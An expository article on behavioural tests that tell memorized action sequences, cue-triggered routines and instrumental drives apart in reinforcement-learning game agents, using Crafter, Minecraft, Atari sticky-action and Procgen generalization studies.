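# Behavioural tests that separate instrumental drives from memorized action sequences in game agents

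## What would count as a drive, and what as a routine

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by giving it points for certain events in an environment and adjusting it so that it earns more. The environment is often a survival game. Agents trained in Minecraft, or in its simpler relative Crafter, come to gather food, make tools and store materials. Behavioural tests check whether these agents are pursuing food and tools as goals. A tester changes something in the agent's situation, such as the map, the inventory or the usefulness of an item, and records what the agent does next.

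Suppose an agent is standing in grassland in Crafter, a two-dimensional game introduced in Hafner (2021), *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities*. The agent's food level has dropped, and there is a cow a few cells to the east. The agent walks over and strikes the cow until the agent's food level goes up. At least four explanations fit this behaviour.

1. A memorized sequence: the agent replays a fixed list of actions in order, whatever it observes (engineers call this open-loop behaviour). Move the cow two cells and the agent strikes empty grass.
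2. A triggered routine: the agent has learned a reaction to a cue, "cow in view, so approach and strike". It finds the cow wherever the cow stands, but it has no other way to food when the cue is missing, and it keeps striking cows when food does nothing for it.
3. A subgoal held as a means: the agent goes after food because food leads to reward. It gets food by whatever route the map allows, and the pursuit fades once food stops being useful for anything rewarded.
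4. A subgoal held for its own sake: the agent is just as flexible about routes, but it carries on, competently, after food has stopped being useful.

Both kinds of subgoal are instrumental drives, meaning tendencies to obtain something useful by different routes in different situations. The four explanations are claims about what the agent would do on maps it has not seen, and none of them requires the agent to feel hungry.

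The border between a routine and a drive is less sharp than the list makes it look. Striking a cow when one is in view and food is low is still a routine, and on familiar maps an agent with a few hundred such routines would look exactly like an agent with a drive for food. The two can be told apart only when the practised reactions fail to produce food and another course of action would. Cues can also trigger a routine in the wrong situation. *Interpretability in Action* (Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues, 2024) reports that the Minecraft agent VPT attacked a villager standing under leaves as though he were a tree trunk.

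### Policies, rewards and discounting

A policy is the trained rule, usually a neural network, that determines the agent's actions. At each step of the game, the policy receives an observation, such as an image of the screen, and returns an action, such as "move left". The environment then produces a new observation and a number called the reward, which the learning algorithm uses to adjust the network.

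An episode is one run of the game, from the start to the player's death or a time limit. A level is one generated map or starting layout. Crafter and Minecraft generate levels from a random seed, a number that fixes the game's random choices, so a tester who reuses a seed gets the same map.

The algorithm works towards a sum of future rewards in which later rewards count for less:

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

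Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ is the reward one step later, and γ, the discount factor, is a number slightly below 1. Rewards matter up to roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead. Small differences in γ have large effects. With γ = 0.997, a reward 100 steps away keeps 74 percent of its value, and with γ = 0.95 it keeps 0.6 percent. Training with γ = 0.95 therefore puts almost no pressure on an agent to do anything whose benefit arrives that late.

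### What a second cow is worth

Each Crafter episode takes place in a new world of 64 by 64 cells with grassland, forests, lakes, mountains and caves. The player has levels of health, food, water and rest. Food, water and rest fall over time, and eating, drinking and sleeping restore them. When any of the three reaches zero, health starts to drain, and it recovers only while the player is not hungry, thirsty or sleepy. The episode ends when health reaches zero and the player dies, or after 10,000 steps.

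The agent's reward comes from achievements and health. The game has 22 achievements, including collecting wood, making a stone pickaxe, eating a cow and waking up after sleep, and the agent gets +1 the first time it unlocks each one in an episode. Repeats earn nothing, as Stanić, Tang and colleagues (2022) state in *Learning to Generalize with Object-centric Agents in the Open World Survival Game Crafter*. The agent also loses 0.1 reward for every health point lost and gains 0.1 for every point regained, up to a maximum health of 9.

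An agent earns a full point for eating its first cow of an episode but no immediate reward for eating the second. The second meal helps only indirectly, by preventing some later loss of health, letting lost health grow back, and keeping the agent alive to unlock its remaining achievements. That makes it much better to study than the first, because its food is purely a means to later reward.

Discounting is one of two complications in interpreting a second meal as a drive. Stanić and colleagues tuned PPO, a standard learning algorithm, for Crafter and chose a discount factor of γ = 0.95, which gives a horizon of about 20 steps. For an agent trained this way, preventing the loss of one health point 100 steps from now is worth about 0.0006 of a point of reward. Training therefore gives the agent a reason to eat when starvation is close, but hardly any reason to eat well before then. If it eats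 early anyway, the cause is probably something other than foresight about health.

The most likely candidate is the first cow. The agent's only input is an image, with a local view of the map above a strip that shows health, food, water, rest and inventory. The rules don't allow the agent to see its achievement count. An agent without memory therefore can't tell whether it has already eaten a cow in this episode, unless something else in the image shows it. Training that teaches it to chase the first cow for +1 will also teach it to chase the second and third. Tools are different because a pickaxe stays visible in the inventory strip once the agent has made it.

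Agents without memory get surprisingly far in Crafter using the inventory shown on screen. One of the memoryless networks that Stanić and colleagues trained unlocked 19 of the 22 achievements within a million steps, and 21 when training ran to 20 million. Hiding the inventory from a smaller memoryless agent lowered its Crafter score, which summarizes success rates on a scale up to 100, from 10.3 to 6.9. A single image holds a lot of information, so these results don't settle whether the agents rely on routines. But reacting to the current image is evidently enough to unlock nearly all the achievements, so progress through them is poor evidence of anything more.

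The benchmark's standard figures don't measure second meals either, because Hafner counts only the share of training episodes in which an agent unlocks an achievement at least once. Agents acting at random ate a cow in 0.4 percent of episodes, three learning agents did so in 12 to 26 percent, and human experts did so in 89 percent. The learning agents plainly learned to eat.

Hafner also trained one agent, DreamerV2, for 50 million steps and watched it play. It sometimes planted many saplings, defended them against monsters and ate the fruit, which he describes as done "to ensure a reliable and steady food supply". He may be right, but an agent that planted ten saplings just to be sure of eating one fruit would look the same to an observer. Eating a plant is an achievement worth +1, and extra saplings make it more likely, because each takes many hundreds of steps to ripen and monsters threaten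 it in the meantime. Under the two explanations, the agent would behave differently after eating the first fruit.

Crafter generates a new world for every episode, so Hafner concludes that an agent is unlikely to have memorized a sequence of actions for a whole episode. This holds for his training setup, but not for an agent trained on a single seed. The changing worlds make only whole-episode memorization implausible, since an agent could still reuse short fixed sequences of actions across worlds.

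### Minecraft agents and directly rewarded tools

In Minecraft the usual challenge is to obtain a diamond. The player has to chop logs, turn them into planks and sticks, build a crafting table, and make a wooden pickaxe to mine stone. The player then makes a stone pickaxe to mine iron ore, smelts the ore in a furnace, and makes an iron pickaxe, the only one of the three that can mine diamonds. If an agent does all this for the sake of the diamond, every tool is a subgoal. The three best-known agents of this kind were also rewarded for the tools during training, so they did not learn to make them only for the sake of the diamond.

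VPT, from OpenAI, first learned to imitate people. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, trained it on about 70,000 hours of online video and then fine-tuned it with reinforcement learning to make a diamond pickaxe. Their reward table lists fifteen items. A wooden pickaxe, a stone pickaxe, a furnace and a crafting table each pay 1, an iron pickaxe pays 4, a diamond 8/3 and a diamond pickaxe 8. Bulk materials pay in fractions up to a quota: eight logs at 1/8 each, twenty planks at 1/20, eleven blocks of cobblestone at 1/11. Making everything on the list takes five logs, and the researchers paid for three more on purpose, as spares. A VPT agent that stored surplus wood would thus be collecting its wages. (In practice it rarely took the extra logs.)

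Discounting makes the iron pickaxe's direct reward matter even more. VPT used a discount factor (γ) of 0.999. Human players often need more than 10,000 actions to find a diamond after making the pickaxe, and over 10,000 actions the diamond's reward of 8/3 shrinks to about 0.0001. Even for an agent that needs only 3,000 steps, the diamond is worth about 0.13 at the moment of crafting. The pickaxe itself gives a reward of 4 immediately, so nearly all the pressure to make it came from its own reward.

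Food does not appear in the table. Baker and colleagues nevertheless saw the imitation-trained model hunt animals and eat berries and mushrooms before any reinforcement learning, presumably because it had learned to do so from the videos. Fine-tuning then penalized the model for drifting away from the imitating policy. This penalty weakened by a fixed factor at each update but still had about 14 percent of its initial strength after the run's roughly 4,000 updates. When a fine-tuned VPT agent eats, a tester therefore has to take seriously the possibility that it is copying people who ate in the videos, alongside the other four explanations.

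DreamerV3 is a cleaner case because it learned Minecraft from scratch, without human data. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, gave it a reward of +1 for each of twelve items, from the first log through the three pickaxes to the diamond, once per episode. Each heart of health lost or restored changed the reward by 0.01. Tool-making was again directly rewarded, but only the first log was, although the agent needs several more for planks, sticks and a table. The second log is therefore the best candidate in DreamerV3's play for a material gathered purely as a means, whereas VPT was rewarded for that log too.

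In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained the successor, Dreamer 4, entirely from 2,541 hours of recorded human play. They first trained a world model, a network that predicts the coming video frames from the player's actions. They then taught the agent to imitate the players on 20 separate tasks, such as mining a log or crafting a stone pickaxe, and to predict from event labels in the recordings when a task counts as done. Finally, they trained the agent by reinforcement learning inside the world model, using those predictions as the reward. The tasks included one for each tool on the way to the diamond but none for food.

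During evaluation, a fixed script sets the order of Dreamer 4's tasks: ten logs, twenty planks, one crafting table, and so on to "mine diamond", which has no limit. With this script, Dreamer 4 made an iron pickaxe in 29 percent of 1,000 episodes and found a diamond in 0.7 percent. The paper also compares two versions trained only by imitation, without the final reinforcement learning. The version with task prompts made an iron pickaxe in 16.9 percent of episodes, and the version without them did so in 0.1 percent. So when Dreamer 4 moves from wood to stone to iron, the script is the first explanation to check. A tester could still examine how flexibly it carries out a single task.

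Testing whether an agent treats tools as a means to an end requires an agent that was not rewarded for tools in training. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) describes a small example, a maze in which the agent collects keys to open chests and is rewarded only for opening the chests. All three Minecraft agents were rewarded for pickaxes in training, so if one of them kept making pickaxes after diamonds were removed from the map, it would still be doing what it was rewarded for.

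### What a frozen agent can notice

Testers usually work with a frozen agent, one whose network no longer learns during the test. Reward shapes a network through learning, so changing the reward during the test does not change the network. Suppose a tester rewrites Crafter's rules so that the agent loses a point for every cow it eats. The screen looks the same as before, so the policy returns the same actions with the same probabilities. The agent therefore keeps eating cows, but that is not evidence that it is attached to them.

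Some agents receive the last reward as an input, but the ones above do not. In Crafter the agent can see its health fall, which coincides with a penalty of 0.1, but the +1 for an achievement does not appear on the screen. VPT sees the Minecraft screen, including pop-up messages for achievements, which would still appear after a researcher changed the reward table. DreamerV3 receives an image, its inventory, its health, hunger and breath, and a record of the largest quantity of each item it has held in the episode. It can learn from that record that it has already reached a milestone, but it receives no reward signal. Its reward-predicting network learned the old rewards, and Hafner and colleagues have the agent choose its actions directly from the policy, without planning ahead, so it never compares outcomes under the new rules during play.

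A changed reward can alter behaviour in two ways. The tester can make the change visible to the agent, for instance by locking the food level at full so that eating no longer moves it, or can let training continue. A frozen network can only use distinctions it learned in training, so if food was useful in every training episode, it was never trained to check whether food is useful. Continued training carries the new reward into the network but also changes the network under test, so the tester measures how fast the old behaviour fades. Dreamer 4, unlike the others, takes the task prompt as an input, so a tester can also switch the prompt while the network stays frozen. This replaces the agent's instruction but does not make its current goal worthless.

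### Where the explanations part

All four explanations predict that the agent eats the cow in the opening scene, so watching that scene repeatedly can't distinguish between them. Langosco and colleagues make the same point about proxies, which are goals that correlate with the rewarded one during training. They say a proxy can be detected only in situations where pursuing it and pursuing the reward lead to different behaviour. For the cow, the explanations make the following predictions in four situations.

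| Situation | Memorized sequence | Triggered routine | Subgoal as a means | Subgoal for its own sake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same seed as in training | eats | eats | eats | eats |
| Cow moved five cells | misses | eats | eats | eats |
| No cow, ripe plant behind a stone wall | replays old steps | gets no food | digs through and eats | digs through and eats |
| Cow in its old place, food of no use, agent can see this | eats | eats | leaves the cow | eats |

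Each row after the first contains a distinguishing level, meaning a level on which two explanations predict different behaviour. No single row can tell all four explanations apart. Moving the cow rules out a memorized sequence but not the other three. Making food useless singles out the subgoal held as a means, but an agent that eats in that row could be running a routine or pursuing food for its own sake, and only the walled plant tells those two apart. The last row also depends on how the tester makes food useless. If the agent's food is full, an agent running a routine with "food low" as part of its cue will also leave the cow alone, and the tester may mistake the routine for a subgoal held as a means.

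If an agent walks away from the walled plant, the test can't show whether it has no drive for food or never learned to dig. Langosco and colleagues distinguish capability failures, in which the agent does nothing sensible in a new situation, from goal misgeneralization, in which it acts competently towards a goal other than the one that training rewarded. Telling them apart requires a capability control, a check that the agent could have behaved otherwise. Here the tester could put something with an undisputed reward, such as the first coal of the episode, behind the same wall and see whether the agent digs.

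## Disturbing the agent's actions to expose a memorized sequence

The memorized sequence is the easiest of the four explanations to test, because it works only where the environment repeats exactly. Researchers developed much of modern reinforcement learning on Atari games, which do repeat exactly. The usual test bed in the 2010s was the Arcade Learning Environment, software that runs dozens of games for the Atari 2600, a 1977 home console. Each game starts in the same state, and the same actions always lead to the same outcome, so an agent that has once found a good list of joystick moves can earn the same score again by repeating the list without looking at the screen.

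People playing on the original console could not rely on a memorized action sequence. Hausknecht and Stone (2015) explain in *The Impact of Determinism on Learning Atari 2600 Games* that programmers had to fix the random seed in the cartridge, but had the game draw a new random number on every frame, including on the title screen. Because people waited for an unpredictable time before starting, their games differed. A computer agent, however, starts on the same frame every time.

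Hausknecht, Lehman and colleagues (2014), in *A Neuroevolution Approach to General Atari Game Playing*, tested how well an agent can play without seeing the game. They evolved neural networks to play 61 Atari games and gave some of them random noise instead of the screen. The noise was unrelated to the game, but it came from a fixed seed and so repeated the same patterns each time. A network could use it as a clock and attach a move to each pattern. These networks scored far better than random play and about as well as SARSA(λ), an established learning algorithm whose agents did receive information about the game. Networks that received the positions of the objects on screen did better still, but networks that received the raw pixels were not significantly better than those given noise.

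### The Brute

*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) describes the Brute, a program built to exploit this repetition.

1. The Brute takes the whole history of the episode, every action and observation since the start, as its current situation. Two episodes that differ in one early move count as different situations from then on, even if their screens look alike later.
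2. It stores these histories as a tree. The start of the game is the root, and each action it has tried leads along a branch to a longer history, with the reward noted on the way.
3. After each episode it goes back along the path it has just played, from the last action to the first, and updates the value of each action.
4. In the next episode it follows the branch with the highest value. Now and then it takes a random action to look for something better, less often in parts of the tree it has already visited many times.

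In a deterministic game the value in step 3 is

q(h, a) = r + γ max q(h′, b)

where r is the reward for taking action a after history h, h′ is the longer history that results, and the maximum runs over the possible next actions b. Untried actions count as minus infinity, so q is the return of the best continuation found so far. One try per action is enough, because the game will never respond differently. The stored observations add nothing either, since the actions alone determine what the screen will show. In effect the Brute replays its best list and tinkers with it.

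Machado and colleagues ran the Brute on five games for 50 million frames each and compared it with a deep Q-network (DQN), which uses recent screens to estimate how much reward each action will bring. The Brute scored about twice as much as DQN in Asterix and Space Invaders but scored lower in the other three games. Machado and colleagues also cite an earlier comparison, which used a different scoring method, where the Brute beat the best learning method of the time in 45 of 55 games.

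Stored action lists later did better. *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2021) presents Go-Explore, a program that keeps the best action list it has found to each place, restores the saved game there and explores further. Its lists beat human scores in all 55 games. People keep rediscovering the method. *Frog Soup* (2025) describes a search program that finds an action list for Frogger, written before its researchers learned that the Brute had already done this. Newer benchmarks can also be deterministic. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) includes a prompt for the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3, which states that every attempt starts from the same state and that the same actions will bring the same results.

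### Sticky actions

Machado and colleagues proposed a small disturbance called sticky actions. At each time step the agent chooses an action a, and the game executes

Aₜ = a with probability 1 − ς, or Aₜ₋₁ with probability ς

where Aₜ₋₁ is the action executed one step earlier and ς, the stickiness, is 0.25. The agent chooses again at the next step, so delays are short. A new action takes effect at once 75 percent of the time, one step late 19 percent of the time, and later than that in the remaining 6 percent.

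An agent that responds to the screen can correct for a slip like this, but one replaying a stored list continues with the same actions even though the player is slightly out of place. A list that changes action only 20 times has a 0.3 percent chance of being played without any delay.

The table gives the average scores of the Brute and DQN with and without sticky actions.

| Game | Brute, no noise | Brute, sticky | DQN, no noise | DQN, sticky |
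|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

The Brute lost 96 percent of its score in Asterix and 90 percent in Space Invaders, while DQN's largest loss was 11 percent. A modest drop is poor evidence of memorization, because noise can also lower the score of an agent that watches the screen. A version of SARSA(λ) that Machado and colleagues tested lost 18 and 19 percent in the same two games. In *Dopamine*, Castro, Moitra and colleagues (2018) also found that sticky actions typically lowered the scores of DQN and its stronger successor Rainbow, though Rainbow stayed ahead.

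### Training under noise versus disturbing a trained agent

Each agent in the table learned under the conditions in which it was scored. The Brute that scored 308 had spent 50 million frames trying to build a tree in a game where the same actions kept leading to new histories. Its collapse therefore shows that the method can't learn under noise, not that noise spoiled a sequence it had already learned.

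The same goes for DQN. The network that scored 3,123 in Asterix was trained with sticky actions throughout. The network that scored 3,501 was never exposed to them, and the table doesn't rule out that it memorized a good deal. To find out whether a particular agent has memorized its moves, a tester has to freeze the trained agent and then add the noise.

Hausknecht and Stone disturbed the actions of two sets of evolved networks, which Machado and colleagues identify as products of HyperNEAT, one of the evolutionary algorithms from the 2014 study. One set, "memorizing-NEAT", had evolved in fully deterministic games, and the other, "randomized-NEAT", in games where 0.5 percent of actions were random. Both were then run on 61 games with increasing amounts of noise. Random actions on just 0.5 percent of frames, about one every three seconds, drastically cut memorizing-NEAT's scores. Randomly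 repeating the previous action lowered memorizing-NEAT's scores just as much but had very little effect on randomized-NEAT's.

Randomized-NEAT serves as a capability control here because its scores show that the disturbed games are still playable. The control is imperfect because its networks were exposed to random actions during evolution, whereas memorizing-NEAT never had to recover from such disturbances.

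The networks in the 2014 study had no memory, so the same input always produced the same action. Memorizing-NEAT therefore couldn't keep track of its place in a list of moves, but it could learn a chain in which each familiar screen triggers a move that leads to the next familiar screen. A disturbed action breaks the chain by producing a screen the network has never seen. The score then collapses just as it would for an agent that ignores the screen and replays a fixed list, even though this agent responds to the screen at every step.

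Training under noise can turn a list of actions into a more robust policy. Ecoffet and colleagues trained networks with sticky actions, using Go-Explore's lists as demonstrations. In Montezuma's Revenge, the networks averaged 43,791 points, compared with 24,758 for the lists, but in Gravitar they scored lower than the lists, with 7,588 compared with 13,385.

### Which disturbances a stored list survives

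Before sticky actions became standard, researchers used several other methods to stop agents from replaying a memorized sequence of actions. An agent can easily get around some of these methods by memorizing more than one sequence.

| Disturbance | One stored list | A separate list for each start |
|---|---|---|
| Random waiting before play begins | usually fails | survives |
| Starting from positions in human games | fails | survives |
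| Occasional random actions | fails | fails |
| Sticky actions | fails if it often changes action | fails if the lists often change action |

Random waiting and human start positions change only the first state, and the game is still deterministic after that. Machado and colleagues note that methods like the Brute still perform well. The agent needs only one action list per starting state, and it can choose the right list from the opening screen. Hausknecht and Stone's waits ran from 0 to 499 frames, which would take up to 500 lists. Waiting changed memorizing-NEAT's score in every game except Pitfall, where the score was zero either way. But it also hurt randomized-NEAT badly, so a drop after a random wait may only mean that the new starting state is hard. Scores from different human start positions also aren't comparable. For example, an agent that takes over a game of Pong late can no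 longer win the full 21 points.

Random actions disturb the whole episode, but they can be fatal through no fault of the agent. In Q\*bert, the player hops around a pyramid, and a single wrong hop can send it over the edge. Sticky actions are gentler because they only prolong an action the agent chose. An agent about to land near the edge can release the joystick in advance, and the old move will probably have stopped by the time it lands.

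Hausknecht and Stone point out in a footnote that sticky actions have no effect on a policy that only ever uses one action. In Freeway, where the player has to cross a busy road, the 2014 evolutionary algorithms quickly produced networks that only pressed "up", and later generations learned to avoid the cars. An up-only network would pass the sticky-action test without responding to anything on the screen.

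The other gap is that the noise may not disturb every part of the game. *STORI* (2025), a taxonomy of randomness in game environments, classifies sticky actions as noise that affects only what the agent's actions can influence. Traffic that ignores the player would still follow the same schedule, which an agent could have memorized. A tester using Crafter can rule this out by changing the seed, but that also changes the map.

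### Replaying the actions without the observations

A complementary test removes the agent's view of the game. The tester records the actions of a successful episode, restores the starting state and replays the actions without running the policy.

Replaying recorded actions in a deterministic game reproduces the episode exactly, even if the player was a person concentrating hard, so a successful replay isn't evidence of memorization. A better test applies the same sticky actions to the recording and to the live agent. If the agent scores no better than its own recording, its observations aren't helping it. If it scores much better, it is adjusting its actions to what it observes.

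The replay also has to succeed without noise before a tester adds any. *DexArena* (2026), a benchmark for simulated robot hands, restored the starting state of 4,112 accepted demonstrations and replayed the actions in the same version of the simulator. Only 3,222 of them, or 78 percent, succeeded again. The rate was 98 percent for opening and closing things and 65 percent for insertion and assembly, where small deviations matter more. Without that baseline, a tester could mistake failures caused by the simulator for evidence that the agent relies on what it sees.

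Some tasks need almost no sensory input. In *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023) made simulated robots walk by swinging each joint in a fixed rhythm, with no sensor input. Across five tasks, this method performed about as well as PPO but worse than SAC, a stronger learning algorithm. Noise in a sensor quickly degraded SAC's performance and had no effect on the fixed-rhythm method, but random pushes to the body did make that method perform worse.

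This suggests scrambling the screen as a second test for game agents. An agent replaying a fixed list of actions without using the screen would carry on as before, but one that had memorized which action follows each familiar screen would fail. The tester should scramble the whole screen, because an agent can ignore one input and still use the rest. Raffin and colleagues also found that SAC, when trained with noise in one sensor, learned to ignore that sensor.

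Recent robot models show that a system with a camera can still act blindly. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested models that had learned from demonstrations and succeeded in over 90 percent of trials on a standard benchmark. When they removed the bottle of salad dressing that a model was supposed to pick up, the model reached for the usual spot and closed its gripper on air. When they put a can of alphabet soup there instead, it picked up the soup. They attribute both results to memorization. The soup result would also fit a triggered routine of grasping whatever object is in the usual place. The empty grasp is harder to explain that way, unless the rest of the scene was the cue.

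An agent can also act without observing the game for part of the time. *Behavioral Cloning Mystery* (2026) compares imitation-trained policies that observe before every action with policies that observe once and then commit to the next 24 actions. On some tasks, the policies that observed before every action failed almost completely, while the others did well. In *Frame Skip Is a Powerful Parameter for Learning to Play Atari*, Braylan, Hollenbeck and colleagues (2015) let agents choose a new action only periodically, and in Seaquest the best of their four settings was one choice every three seconds. A tester can measure how long an agent acts without observing by disturbing a single action and counting the steps until the agent corrects for it.

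### A triggered routine passes too

Suppose a sticky action carries the Crafter agent one cell too far on its way to the cow. An agent replaying a memorized sequence will miss the cow, while one following a triggered routine or a drive for food will still reach it. The same happens when a tester moves the cow. The triggered routine still works because sticky actions change the player's position but don't remove the cues, which are all the routine needs.

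Agents that score highly in Atari may still rely on shortcuts. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) reports that agents consistently failed on simplified versions of the games they had trained on, because they had learned shortcuts that led them to pick the right actions for the wrong reasons. Such a shortcut can keep working under any number of sticky actions, as long as the cue it depends on stays on the screen. So an agent that uses more than one action to recover from the noise is not replaying a fixed list. But it may still be unable to get food when there is no cow, and only a change of map can reveal this.

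## Moving the agent to new maps and new rules

The usual test for a memorized map is to train an agent on one set of levels and score it on another. A researcher picks, say, seeds 1 to 500, trains the agent only on those, freezes the network and has it play levels it has never encountered. The difference between the two scores is the generalization gap:

G = R(training levels) − R(new levels)

where R is the average total reward per episode. A large gap means that much of what the agent learned works only on the levels it practised. A small gap is harder to interpret, because an agent that plays badly everywhere has one too. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, found small gaps of this sort in some of their games.

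A tester can make a level new in three ways. The first is to change only the seed, so that the generator places the same objects by the same rules but in a new layout. This exposes a memorized sequence. The second is to change the generator's settings, which alters the number of objects or their looks, for example by adding four times as many cows or changing their colour. Making cows rare can expose a routine that needs a cow in view. The third is to move an object away from its usual place. If cows have always stood on grass, putting them in a cave helps to show whether the agent was after the cows or the grass.

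### How many levels it takes

Agents that have mastered ten levels of a video game often fail catastrophically on the eleventh, according to *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The study introduced CoinRun, a game in which the player runs and jumps past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. A program generates the levels, so researchers can make as many as they like. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI's CoinRun tests the adaptability of reinforcement learning agents*, eight agents trained on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and a ninth trained on about two million, so that it never played the same level twice. The agents trained on 4,000 and even 16,000 levels still overfitted, meaning that they did better on their training levels than on new ones.

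Cobbe and colleagues then built Procgen, a collection of 16 such games that includes CoinRun. They trained agents with PPO for 200 million steps on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels. In almost every game the agents strongly overfitted to the small sets, and some games needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between performance on familiar and new levels. OpenAI's announcement, *Procgen Benchmark* (2019), reports that agents begin to cope with new levels after training on 500 to 1,000 levels. An agent can therefore have a real skill and still do better on familiar levels.

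Each Procgen level is deterministic, so an agent could in principle store a separate list of actions for each one, as with the varied starts in Atari. With 100 training levels, an agent practises each one for an average of two million steps. The average falls to 2,000 steps with 100,000 levels, which leaves little time to perfect a separate list for each.

If agents only memorized, their scores on the training levels should fall as the set grows, because the same network has to store more in the same number of training steps. Cobbe and colleagues found that in many games these scores rose instead once the set passed a certain size. They suggest that a varied set of levels acts as a curriculum, where learning one level helps the agent on others.

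The researchers also tried a fixed sequence of levels. Every episode started on the same level, each success led to the next level in the sequence, and any failure ended the episode. In most games the agents became competent on the first several levels, though they rarely got past the twentieth. When the researchers shuffled the levels, the scores showed that the agents had learned almost nothing about the game in general, even though their progress during training would have looked like skill to an observer.

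The number of training levels needed depends on the game, the network and the training method. A tester therefore can't assume that 500 or 10,000 levels will be the right number for Crafter or Minecraft, and has to measure the gap for the agent in question. Larger networks generalized better in Procgen. OpenAI's *Quantifying generalization in reinforcement learning* reports that standard methods against overfitting also narrowed the gap with a fixed set of 500 CoinRun levels. One of these methods was dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training.

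### From one Crafter world to many

Standard Crafter training uses a new world for every episode, so there is no gap to measure between performance on training maps and new maps. To create one, a researcher has to train an agent on a single seed. Ferrao and Cunha (2025) did this in *World Model Agents with Change-Based Intrinsic Motivation* with DreamerV3 and IMPALA, an algorithm that learns without a world model.

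In the first million steps, each agent explored one fixed Crafter world without earning anything for achievements. Its only reward was for novelty:

r = 1 / (n(s) + n(c))

where n(s) counts visits to the current state and n(c) counts how often the latest change in the environment has occurred. The researchers then froze this network and added a second one, which trained for another million steps in worlds with random seeds and received the normal Crafter reward. The two networks chose actions jointly, by adding up their preferences for each action.

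DreamerV3 consistently earned more than IMPALA in the random worlds. This is little evidence for or against memorization, because the second network kept learning in those worlds and could have compensated for anything the first had learned that worked only on its single map. DreamerV3 also beat IMPALA when both started from scratch, so its lead may not come from training in the fixed world. The comparison in the random worlds also used only one training run per algorithm. A direct test would run the frozen first network alone, in its old world and in several hundred new ones, and compare how much it explores and collects in each.

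Even a perfect score on new Crafter worlds would not rule out triggered routines, because a new seed changes the terrain but not the inventory strip. The memoryless network played in a new world every time and still unlocked 21 of the 22 achievements, missing only the diamond, which is rare. Stanić and colleagues think that such agents use the strip as a scratchpad. Reactions like "wood in the strip, table nearby, no pickaxe, so make a pickaxe" work on every map.

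They also trained agents with an LSTM, a network that carries information forward from earlier images. With the strip visible, the smaller LSTM agent did barely better than its memoryless counterpart. With the strip hidden, it scored 7.7 against the memoryless agent's 6.9, so memory seems to replace a little of the information in the strip. Hiding the strip is not a clean test for routines, because it also hides the food level, which an agent with a genuine drive for food needs to detect hunger.

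### More cows, fewer cows and cows of another colour

Stanić and colleagues made CrafterOOD, a set of 15 modified Crafter environments, by changing the numbers and colours of the objects that agents deal with most often. OOD stands for "out of distribution", meaning unlike the training data. A normal Crafter world has about 189 trees, 26 cows and 15 zombies. Their most plentiful version has 764 trees, 100 cows and 3 zombies, and their harshest has 52 trees, 6 cows and 60 zombies. All 22 achievements remain possible in every version.

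The table shows Crafter scores after a million training steps, averaged over ten runs. Two of the agents are object-centric. One divides the image into patches and learns which to attend to, and the other learns a small set of "slots" that each pick out part of the image.

| Agent | Trained and scored in normal worlds | Trained in plentiful worlds, scored in normal ones | Trained in plentiful worlds, scored in harsh ones |
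|---|---|---|---|
| Memoryless, small | 10.3 | 8.8 | 3.0 |
| Memoryless, large | 11.6 | 9.8 | 3.3 |
| LSTM, small | 10.4 | 9.1 | 3.0 |
| LSTM, large | 12.1 | 9.8 | 3.4 |
| Object-centric, patches | 11.1 | 12.8 | 4.9 |
| Object-centric, slots | 10.0 | 8.8 | 4.2 |

The agents in the last column scored between 14.6 and 17.8 in the plentiful worlds, so each of them lost more than 70 percent of its score when moved to the harsh worlds.

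Part of any such drop comes from the harder world and would affect any agent. Comparing the first two columns removes that part, because both give scores in normal worlds. Five of the six agents scored 1.2 to 2.3 points lower there after plentiful training than after normal training. The patch-based agent scored 1.7 points higher, so training in plentiful worlds does not always hurt performance. The last column has no such comparison, because Stanić and colleagues did not report agents trained in harsh worlds. Without that capability control, we can't tell how much of the collapse is due to habits from the plentiful worlds and how much to 20 times as many zombies.

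The change from plenty to scarcity could still be a good test for a food drive. A Crafter agent sees 63 of the world's 4,096 cells at a time. If cows were spread evenly, it would have an average of 1.5 in view in the plentiful world and 0.1 in the harsh one. The routine "cow in view, so approach and strike" would nearly always be triggered in the first world but seldom in the second, where the agent would have to search for cows or grow plants. A tester should reduce only the number of cows, leave the zombies unchanged, and count meals, which the Crafter score doesn't measure.

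In a different test, the researchers changed colours, giving each of several objects, including trees, cows and zombies, three alternative looks. Agents trained only with the standard look then played in worlds that contained only the alternatives. The small memoryless agent's score fell from 10.5 to 7.3, and the small LSTM agent's fell from 10.7 to 5.8. When each alternative made up 16 percent of the objects in training, the small memoryless agent's score did not fall. At 4 percent it lost one point, and at 1 percent the agent did as badly as with no exposure.

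A hungry agent that walks past a cow of an unfamiliar colour has probably failed to recognize it as a cow. That would happen whether the agent had a memorized routine or a drive, so a tester looking for drives should keep objects looking the same as they did in training.

### The coin at the end of the level

In CoinRun, the coin is at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. Reaching it earns 10 points, the only reward in the game, and ends the episode. Agents that run to the right and agents that seek the coin therefore earn the same reward on every level the generator makes, so testing them on even a hundred thousand new layouts would not distinguish them.

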